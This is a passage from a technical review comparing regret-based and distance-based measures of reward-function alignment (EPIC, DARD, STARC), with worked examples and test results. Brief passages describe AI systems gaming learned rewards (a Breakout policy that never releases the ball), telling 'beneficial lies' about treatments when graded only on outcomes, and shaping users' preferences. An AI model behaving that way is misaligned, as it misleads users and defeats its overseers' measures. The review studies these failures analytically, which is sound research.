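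The percentile is called value at risk, a term from finance. Brown and colleagues object that it ignores whatever happens beyond the percentile, including rare catastrophes. They prefer conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases. Suppose an assistant could give a new reply, F. The evidence suggests a 99% chance that the user likes F as much as A and a 1% chance that it is as bad for her as E. Her possible losses are then:

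| Reply given | Average | 95% value at risk | Average of worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (Agent 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E (Agent 2) | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| F | 1.1 | 0 | 22 | 110 |

F looks better than D by the average and perfect by value at risk. Its danger shows up in the average of the worst 5%. By the worst case, F looks no better than E.

Worst cases have their own problem, because almost anything unfamiliar could conceivably be terrible. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids a new patch of red floor in case it is lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown and Niekum likewise found that a worst-case bound was often too loose to be informative, because it allowed for reward functions that the demonstrations made very unlikely. (Skalse and co-authors' worst-case regret is a worst case over changes of policy, not over reward functions.)

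The 2020 paper combines the overall average with the average of the worst cases, using weights set by the user. With the 5% tail, F beats D only if the overall average gets more than about 91% of the weight. This seems a sensible way to choose between them, but setting the weight requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the 1% also needs a source. If none of the sampled reward functions include the danger, no column of the table will reflect it.

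*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) gives an example where the average return was misleading. In the video game Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball, and so never scores, had a high expected return under the learned distribution of reward functions. But its fifth-percentile return was far lower than that of a weak policy that scored about two points per game.

### Whether preferences are the right standard

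All these versions of regret take the person's preferences as the standard. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because they change over time, leave hard choices unresolved, and may be morally unacceptable. For example, an assistant that helps an angry user hurt someone has zero regret when measured against the user's preferences at that moment.

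The paper proposes judging an AI system by norms that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would respect a user's values and let those values develop, but would refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. The paper also accepts reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. It argues that the human raters who train language models mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. If so, much of the regret that researchers describe as measured against human preferences is already measured against a role's norms.

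The problem is worse if the system can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system that shapes people's desires can satisfy their expressed preferences just as well as one that respects their agency. If Agent 2 persuaded the user to want E, its regret would be zero by her new utilities and still 110 by her old ones. But always using the old utilities would count every change of mind as a loss, even when it came from learning something.

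Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject preferences for a different reason. They argue that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that people with harmful values who negotiate may simply end up endorsing those values. They propose instead making AI systems as competent as possible within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Preferences would still govern style and the many trade-offs within those constraints.

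These objections are mainly about which standard to use, and the regret formula works with any standard that assigns values to policies. A negotiated norm could replace the user's utilities in $J_1$. But if the norm leaves two outcomes incomparable, there is no single best value to subtract from.

Regret suits fixed constraints less well, because gains in one place can offset losses in another. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. A count of violations would catch these lies, while regret could fall with each one that succeeded. But they concede that how strictly to enforce honesty is a compromise with what users will tolerate, so someone still has to decide how many violations are acceptable.

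## EPIC: comparing reward functions without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that takes less computation than the rollout method and avoids its training errors. EPIC rewrites each reward function in a standard form and then measures how closely the two forms correlate.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, can make a reward function look quite different without changing the behaviour it favours. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

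$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains by entering a state with high potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, because everything in between cancels. The first part shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same.

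Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before finding it, whereas a shaped reward can guide each step. Adding anything other than potential shaping to a reward function can change which policies are best in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping.

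Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a kitchen and earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5, the kitchen's potential be 4, and the hall's potential be 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

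The shaped rewards seem to penalize the agent for staying in the kitchen, but it loses more by leaving, so going there and staying is still the best policy.

### The canonical reward

EPIC produces the last column of that table with a formula for what Gleave and colleagues call the canonically shaped reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

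$S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the same distribution over states, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions.

Each average removes one part of the shaping. If the potential of $s$ rises by 1, the reward for the step falls by 1. The average reward for leaving $s$ also falls by 1, so subtracting that average cancels the change. If the potential of $s'$ rises by 1, the reward for the step rises by $\gamma$, but the average reward for leaving $s'$ falls by 1, so the second term falls by $\gamma$, which cancels the rise. The final term cancels the average potentials that the other two introduce, along with any constant added to every reward.

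In the shaped version of the example, the average reward is 1.5 for steps out of the hall, −2.5 for steps out of the kitchen, and −0.5 for all steps together. The canonical reward for going from hall to kitchen is then $3-1.25-1.5+0.25=0.5$. The original rewards give the same value, $1+0.25-0.5-0.25=0.5$.

These averages include steps that no agent could take, because the formula draws $S'$ without regard to where the agent is. Gleave and colleagues chose this design because it requires no transition probabilities and because a move that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. However, a learned reward function may give arbitrary values to impossible steps, and those values enter the averages.

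Broad distributions limit how much an error on a single transition can change the averages. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 1 changes them by at most about 0.0025.

### Pearson distance and coverage

EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation $\rho$, which ignores positive rescaling:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

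The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Uncorrelated rewards score 0.71, not 0.5. In the kitchen example, the original and shaped rewards are 0.45 apart without canonicalisation and 0 apart with it.

The formula satisfies the triangle inequality because it is half the straight-line distance between the two canonical rewards after each is standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sourbut et al.'s distance between utility functions has the same form if its normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

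EPIC computes its correlation over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which the evaluator chooses. This distribution might weight every transition equally, or it might reflect the transitions that occur when a policy acts at random.

The reward here depends only on which of the five replies the user gets. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) shows that canonicalisation just subtracts a constant from a reward that depends only on the next state. EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the utilities. With equal coverage of all five replies, Agent 1 has a correlation of 0.999 with the user and a distance of 0.023, compared with −0.69 and 0.919 for Agent 2.

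Unlike the plain pair count, EPIC identifies the dangerous agent, because it uses the size of the user's utilities. Reply E alone accounts for about 80% of the variance in those utilities. If E were merely dull, with a utility of 6 for both the user and Agent 1, both agents would be at an EPIC distance of 0.71 from the user.

The result also depends on coverage. If E never appears in the sample, Agent 1 looks like the user's exact opposite, and Agent 2 looks identical to her:

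| E's share of coverage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01% | 0.718 | 0.386 |
| 0.1% | 0.310 | 0.616 |
| 1% | 0.102 | 0.747 |
| 20% | 0.023 | 0.919 |

The agents' ranking reverses when E makes up about 0.03% of the distribution. Such a small share is enough only because E is so bad for the user. These distances are exact, however, and estimates from a sample can differ. If E makes up 0.1% of the distribution and the evaluator draws 1,000 replies, there is a 37% chance that none of them is E, and the estimates will then be those in the first row.

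### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided that the coverage is adequate. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for the person's reward function $R_1$, and $\pi_2$ the best policy for the agent's, $R_2$. With finitely many states and actions,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

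where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the person's rewards over the coverage distribution.

$K$ measures how badly the coverage under-represents what the policies do. For every transition and every time step, $K$ times the transition's share of the coverage must be at least the probability that $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ makes that transition at that step. If a policy makes a transition with probability 1/2 at some time step and the coverage gives it a weight of 1 in 1,000, $K$ must be at least 500. If the coverage leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no finite $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

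The 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The first 2 arises because the proof allows for two errors, one in the best achievable value and one in the value of the agent's policy. The second 2 arises because EPIC is half a straight-line distance. The 4 comes from converting canonical rewards back to the original ones.

For the five replies, $\gamma$ is 0 because nothing follows the choice. $K$ is 5 because each best policy always gives one reply, which has a weight of 1/5 under equal coverage. The root-mean-square size of the user's utilities is 45.4. The bound for Agent 1 is therefore 84, while the actual loss is 3 and the largest possible loss is 110. The bound for Agent 2 is over 3,300, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

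With more outcomes, $K$ can be very large. If every conceivable transition gets equal weight, $K$ is guaranteed only to be at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions. Leaving out impossible transitions lowers $K$, but some of them may become possible later.

When $K$ is large, regret can be high even if the EPIC distance is small. Suppose there are 1,000 replies, half worth 1 to the user and half worth 0, and an agent agrees with her except that it values one of the worthless replies at 1.1. With equal coverage, the EPIC distance is only 0.035, but the agent picks that reply, so the user's normalised regret is 1. This is consistent with the theorem because $K$ is 1,000.

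The EPIC bound is also useful only when the distance is below 1/8, because the coverage assumption alone limits the regret to $2K\lVert R_1\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the agent's rewards are. A version that uses the size of the canonical reward, rather than the original reward, is useful up to 1/2 and lowers Agent 1's bound from 84 to 20.

For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues replace $K$ with an assumption that rewards change smoothly, plus a term for how far the coverage distribution is from the transitions the policies make. In both settings, regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, if the coverage is broad enough.

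There is no matching guarantee in the other direction. As noted earlier, regret is always zero where actions have no effect on the next state, and this holds even for opposite reward functions. No distance computed from rewards alone can therefore give a positive lower limit on regret in every environment. (Skalse and co-authors later proved that EPIC is neither sound, in the sense defined earlier, nor complete, which is the corresponding guarantee in the other direction.)

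### Tests against two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines to compare with EPIC because no established alternative existed. One, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two reward functions give to the same episodes. It is easy to compute, but like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, it is sensitive to shaping when starting states vary, and shaping can then change it to almost any value.

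To compare two reward functions, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the functions equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second. It divides that distance by the distance it would find if the first function were all zeros, so the scale of the second function doesn't matter. NPEC ignores shaping by design, but it isn't always symmetric, and in large environments a program can only approximate the search.

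In a three-by-three grid world, the EPIC distance between a sparse reward function and a shaped, rescaled version of it was 0. The distance was 0.27 between the two cliff reward functions described earlier, whose best routes differ only on slippery ground.

In another task, PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. For a pair of equivalent reward functions, the EPIC distance was below 0.001, while the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56. ERC did better in one respect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The EPIC distance between running and backflipping rewards was about 0.71 whether or not they rewarded movement in the same direction, while the ERC distance was smaller when they did.

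EPIC was also fast. On PointMass, 25 comparisons took under two hours at full precision. A version with fewer samples took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. NPEC's widest interval was 0.32, and the paper's text gives its running time as 31 hours, although the paper's table lists about eight. Training policies instead would have taken about four hours, with three runs for each of the five reward functions.

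The most informative test used PointMaze, the maze with a movable wall. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward function's distance from the true one under coverage from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function and scored those policies by the true one. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) trains a policy and a reward function together.

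| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
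| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned reward functions, small EPIC distances went with good returns, even after the wall had moved. EPIC ranked the four in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, and its distances were more stable than those of NPEC and ERC. Measured by NPEC, the states-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 for ERC and from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

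There are only four reward functions, though, and they fall into two groups, one very close to the true reward and one far from it. The final results show that EPIC can separate good reward functions from bad ones, but not whether a distance of 0.2 is much worse than 0.1. Partly trained reward functions provide better support, because their EPIC distance and regret fell together during training.

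Bad enough coverage can also reverse the ranking. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the reward function fitted to labels scored 0.705, while the second AIRL reward function scored 0.558 despite being much worse in practice.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues built Mirage, the last reward function in the table, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it gives a larger reward than the true goal does. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and off the expert's route.

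Under random coverage, Mirage is only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned reward functions. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, because the estimate depends on how often a random agent reaches the mirage. Under expert coverage, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet policies trained on Mirage earn about −30 by the true reward, compared with about −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

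The problem showed up under mixed coverage, where Mirage's distance was 0.397. The expert takes the agent around the wall, and the random actions then make it stray far enough to find the mirage. The problem did not show up under four other kinds of coverage. Mirage's distance was 0.042 when the researchers drew states, actions and next states independently from the random agent's records, and less than 0.001 under the other three, one of which came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

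Agent 2 is the five-reply version of Mirage. It agrees with the user exactly except on one outcome, which it overrates, so it looks perfect until that outcome enters the sample. The regret bound holds in both cases, but leaving out the critical outcome, or nearly doing so, makes $K$, or the term that replaces it in continuous spaces, too large for the bound to limit the loss.

Gleave and colleagues reply that any black-box test, including training a policy, can only be informative about the transitions it visits. That is true, but the two methods visit different transitions. Training a policy on Mirage pushes it towards high reward, so it tends to find the mirage even if nobody suspects that it exists. EPIC's coverage is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on where the candidate reward function assigns high reward. The mixture worked because it happened to pass near the mirage, and it would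 have missed one in a corner that neither the expert nor the random agent reached.

An evaluator could add transitions from a policy trained on the candidate itself. This should help because the bound is tightest when coverage resembles the behavior of the two optimal policies. But it requires training a policy for each candidate, which EPIC was meant to avoid.

### When most transitions are missing

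In practice, an evaluator may have only a log of steps and their rewards, with no way to find the reward for any other step. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that canonicalisation then stops working properly. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

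One experiment demonstrated the problem by adding random potential shaping 1,000 times to a constant reward over eight states. Canonicalisation should give the same answer every time, and it did when the data included every transition. With about a third of the transitions missing, the canonical reward of a single step had a standard deviation of 2.84, which rose to 7.36 with 77% missing. The usual estimate divides by the full number of transitions even when some are missing, so its averages are too small to cancel the shaping.

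Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, averages over the states that actually follow one another in the data and adds further terms to remove the remaining shaping. It was more stable in these tests but needs far more computation for large samples.

The problem is less serious for a learned reward function, because a program can evaluate it on any step. Human labels are harder to extend to the missing steps, which nobody has labelled.

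### Later uses

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances like EPIC as particularly suitable for offline evaluation on datasets that contain the true rewards. Such datasets are rare for tasks that are hard to specify, so Rocamonde and colleagues used human labels instead. They wanted a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, and used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to score how well each camera image fitted the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". A person labelled a set of images as kneeling or not, and the researchers computed the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and those labels.

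The EPIC distance fell steadily across four CLIP models of increasing size, but the trained robots' success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, over two training runs. EPIC ranked the models sensibly but did not show at what point the robots would start to succeed.

More recent work on models that handle both images and text uses EPIC in a similar way. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training method reduced the distance to the true reward in every environment tested. The benchmark in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards by their EPIC distance from the true ones, averaged over trajectories. If the correlation is computed separately for each trajectory, a predictor could score perfectly by tracking how the reward rises and falls within each one, even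 if its rewards don't distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

Other researchers use EPIC during training. In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) start with demonstrations from two experts, such as one driver who favours speed and one who favours saving energy. They learn a reward function for each expert, then train new reward functions to be at chosen EPIC distances from both. The two target distances add up to the distance between the experts' reward functions, which is the smallest total the triangle inequality allows. This steers the new reward functions towards compromises between the two. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) also builds on EPIC, using a version for rewards that depend only on what the agent sees.

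The least encouraging evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in which language models repeatedly write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. On ten robot-arm tasks, the reward functions from three of the four methods had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random ones. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Overall, the distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies performed, although the correlation on individual tasks ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

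Part of the explanation may be that EPIC ignores shaping by design. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how quickly an agent finds it, and these policies had limited training. Two reward functions at distance zero can therefore produce robots that behave very differently. The coverage was also narrow, with 1,024 transitions from a competent policy for each comparison, much like the expert coverage with which EPIC failed to detect Mirage.

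The reference reward was an imperfect standard. On two tasks in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. A reward function at distance zero from that reference would also reward the hopping.

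## DARD and STARC: distances tied to worst-case regret

If the EPIC distance between two reward functions is zero, they favour the same policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues found that distances above zero are much harder to interpret. Two small examples, simplified from their proofs, show why.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and a fair coin is flipped after each choice. The person's reward function gives 100 for heads and 1 for going left. The agent's gives 100 for heads and 1 for going right. Since the choices don't affect the coin, the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and the person's normalised regret from the agent's best policy is 1. But the reward for heads dominates the correlation, so with equal coverage the EPIC distance is 0.01. Raising the reward for heads brings the distance as close to zero as we like while the regret stays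 at 1, so EPIC is not sound.

EPIC's regret bound still holds in this example because it scales with the root-mean-square size of the person's rewards, about 71 here, while the choice of policy changes her reward by at most 1 per step. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with what policies can achieve, not with the size of the rewards. That is reasonable for judging an agent's choices, but someone with 100 at stake on every toss may hardly notice the 1. Another merit of EPIC's bound, which the paper makes clearer by strengthening it, is that one constant covers every set of transition probabilities and every change of policy that the agent's rewards favour.

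The EPIC distance can also be large when two reward functions order all policies identically. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for pressing a button in the hall. One reward function gives 1 if the agent is still in the hall afterwards and 0.01 if it ends up in the kitchen, and another swaps the two amounts. In any given environment, a press has a fixed positive average reward under each function, so both order all policies identically. With two states, two actions, equal coverage and a discount factor of 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is 0.76, more than the 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

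Both errors arise because EPIC compares the rewards for individual next states, whereas a policy's value depends only on the average of those rewards. Computing that average requires information about where each action leads.

### DARD: leaving out the impossible steps

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, had already brought this information into the comparison, for a different reason. They wanted to keep impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, out of EPIC's averages, because learned reward functions give such steps arbitrary values. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) changes the averages:

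$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr].$$

DARD uses the same terms as EPIC, but $S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. It still removes potential shaping, and its last step, as in EPIC, is to compute the Pearson distance.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a scene full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The table gives each reward function's distances from the true reward under random coverage, and the average true return of policies trained on it.

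| Environment | Reward function | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Fitted to reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

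Policies trained on the learned functions in Bouncing Balls outperform those trained on the true reward because the researchers fitted the functions to a shaped version of it, which is easier to learn from. EPIC still places both functions about as far from the true reward as unrelated rewards. In Reacher, it ranks the two learned functions in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are too close to show that training on one of them loses more than half the return. The Bouncing Balls test also somewhat favors DARD, because the researchers gave the learned functions an input chosen to make impossible steps a problem.

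DARD needs a model of the environment, which can be learned. A learned model usually gave almost the same distances as the simulator, but with expert coverage in Reacher it lowered the distance for the comparison-based reward from 0.251 to 0.210. An inaccurate model can therefore make a flawed reward function look better than it is. DARD also works poorly where all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because subtracting the neighbours' rewards leaves mostly noise. This happens, for example, when a robot moves towards a goal in tiny increments.

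Skalse and colleagues object to the formula. Its last term depends on $s$ and $s'$ jointly, unlike the terms in potential shaping, so the transformed reward function may order policies differently from the original. Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. The last term can still include impossible transitions, because $S''$ follows $s'$ and need not be reachable from $S'$.

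They demonstrate the last problem with three states in a fixed cycle and two reward functions that are zero on every possible step but differ on the impossible ones. DARD gives a positive distance even though nothing the agent does matters under either function. But they draw the start and end states independently, so the comparison already includes impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues drew whole transitions from the records of a policy, which would have excluded those steps. The general problem remains when an action can lead to several states, since $S'$ and $s'$ may then be different successors of the same state.

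More seriously, Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD, and the coin example rules out any such bound that scales with what policies can achieve. DARD's averages are all equal in that example, so it gives the same distance as EPIC, 0.01. Raising the payment for heads again moves the distance towards zero while the regret stays at 1.

### Building a STARC metric

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues based on a theorem. In a given environment, two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. A STARC metric removes these three kinds of difference, then measures the distance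 between the resulting reward functions.

The first step is canonicalisation, which removes shaping and redistribution. The most practical formula is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr].$$

$\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under a fixed policy $\pi$, which can be any policy, even one that acts at random. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the value of each state by $\Phi(s)$, so the two value terms cancel what the shaping added. Reinforcement learning researchers call the result an advantage. It measures how much better it is to take action $a$ now and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start.

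In the coin example, with $\pi$ choosing at random, canonicalization removes the payments for heads. The person's canonical reward is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the agent's is −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right.

The next step, normalisation, divides each canonical reward function by its size so that the unit no longer matters. A function that is zero everywhere stays unchanged. The size can be the sum of the absolute values (the $L_1$ norm), the square root of the sum of squares ($L_2$), or the largest absolute value ($L_\infty$). Skalse and colleagues show that the gap between the best and worst achievable values, $\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)$, also works.

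The last step measures the distance between the two standardised functions, using any of these norms or another metric that stays within constant multiples of one of them. If both steps use $L_2$ and the distance is halved so that its maximum is 1, the two reward functions in the coin example are at distance 1, and the two button functions are at distance 0. Any STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions order all policies the same way.

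That property holds for one environment at a time. Suppose one reward function rewards heads and another rewards tails. While the coin is fair and nobody can influence it, both rank all policies equally, so their STARC distance is 0. If the agent later learns to place the coin by hand, they rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Their EPIC distance is 1 throughout. Skalse and colleagues do not consider STARC's dependence on the environment a meaningful limitation, because computing VAL requires only samples, which an evaluator can take from the environment where the agent will work. That answer is adequate when the evaluator knows which environment that will be.

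### Soundness and completeness

Write $W$ for worst-case regret. A sound pseudometric $d$, as defined earlier, keeps $W$ at or below some constant $U$ times the distance. A complete one keeps $W$ at or above some positive constant $L$ times the distance. (Completeness also requires a distance of zero between two reward functions that are both indifferent among all policies.) A pseudometric with both properties therefore satisfies, for every pair of reward functions,

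$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;W\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and completeness means that practically interchangeable reward functions are never far apart. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric has both properties when there are finitely many states and actions.

The argument for soundness is short. If two standardised reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ on every step, the values they give to any policy differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. When the agent moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, its reward function may undervalue $\pi_1$ and overvalue $\pi_2$ by up to this amount each, so the person loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Undoing the normalisation gives a bound on her actual loss.

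A further result follows almost at once. If two distances are both sound and complete, each is tied to the same worst-case regret, so each must lie between constant multiples of the other:

$$\frac{L_2}{U_1}\,d_2\;\le\;d_1\;\le\;\frac{U_2}{L_1}\,d_2.$$

Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly, and that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions.

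### Angles between reward functions

The lower bound is easier to understand geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each possible step, with later occurrences discounted. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that step. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per step, and the policies together fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. A reward function gives the direction in which value rises fastest. Canonicalisation removes the components of that direction along which the polytope has no width, since they cannot affect any comparison between policies.

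If the person's direction and the agent's are almost the same, nearly every change that is an improvement for one is an improvement for the other. As the angle between them grows, the agent can improve the outcome more by its own standard while making it worse by hers. Skalse and colleagues prove completeness by placing a small ball inside the polytope and choosing two opposite points on its surface that the agent rates equally. The person's values for those points differ in proportion to the ball's diameter and the sine of the angle. Every STARC metric is equivalent to this angle, up to constants.

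In the simple case of the five replies, the policies are lotteries over A to E. If $\pi$ is a random policy, VAL subtracts the average utility from each column, and the halved $L_2$ version of STARC equals EPIC with equal coverage. This distance is 0.023 for Agent 1, whose direction is 2.6° from the user's, and 0.919 for Agent 2, whose direction is 134° from the user's.

Worst-case regret covers choices among gambles as well as certain replies. Getting A for certain has a utility of 7 for Agent 1. Agent 1 would exchange it for a gamble that gives E with probability $x$ and D otherwise, as long as $10-110x$ is at least 7, so $x$ can be at most 3/110. At that probability, the user's expected utility falls from 10 to about 4.08, a loss of 5.92 out of 110, or 5.4%. She loses no more than this in any exchange Agent 1 would accept. The loss is almost twice the 2.7% she loses when Agent 1 gives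 its favourite reply, because Agent 1 will accept a small risk of the dangerous reply to move from A to D, which is already a loss for the user.

For Agent 2, the worst exchange is from A to E, and the regret is 100%. The regret is also 100% in the other direction, because the user would approve a move from E to D, which takes Agent 2 from its best reply to its worst. It was 25% when only the user's favourite reply counted. Worst-case regret can differ between the two directions, but soundness and completeness keep the two values within a factor of $U/L$ of each other.

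### What the constants hide

The theorems establish that $U$ and $L$ exist, but not how large they are. Both depend on the environment and on the chosen norms. Skalse and colleagues derive them from general facts about norms in finite-dimensional spaces and do not calculate them for an actual environment. $L$ depends partly on the size of the ball that fits inside the polytope, and that ball can be tiny if the agent has little influence over some states.

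For one member of the family, we can calculate the constant $U$ from the steps of the soundness proof. If we normalise by the range of achievable values and measure the largest difference on any step, then $U=2/(1-\gamma)$. For a single decision with nothing after it, $U$ is 2. Dividing the user's and Agent 1's utilities by 110 leaves a largest difference of 3/110, so the bound on worst-case regret is 5.45%, slightly above the true 5.38%. For Agent 2 the bound exceeds 100%, as expected.

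The guarantee is weaker for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.95, $U$ is 40, and the guarantee is uninformative for distances above 0.025. Computing the range also requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward function, which distances of this kind were meant to avoid.

STARC metrics that are equivalent up to constants can still differ greatly in practice. The agent described earlier agrees with the user on 1,000 replies, except that it overrates one worthless reply, which leads to a regret of 100%. The halved $L_2$ version of STARC gives the same distance as EPIC, 0.035, so its $U$ must be at least 29. With a million replies, the distance falls to about 0.001, and $U$ must be around 900. The version that uses the largest difference gives about 1.04 with 1,000 replies and does not shrink as more are added. Both versions are sound and complete, but only the second would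 help an evaluator notice a single badly overrated reply among many.

### Tests on random environments

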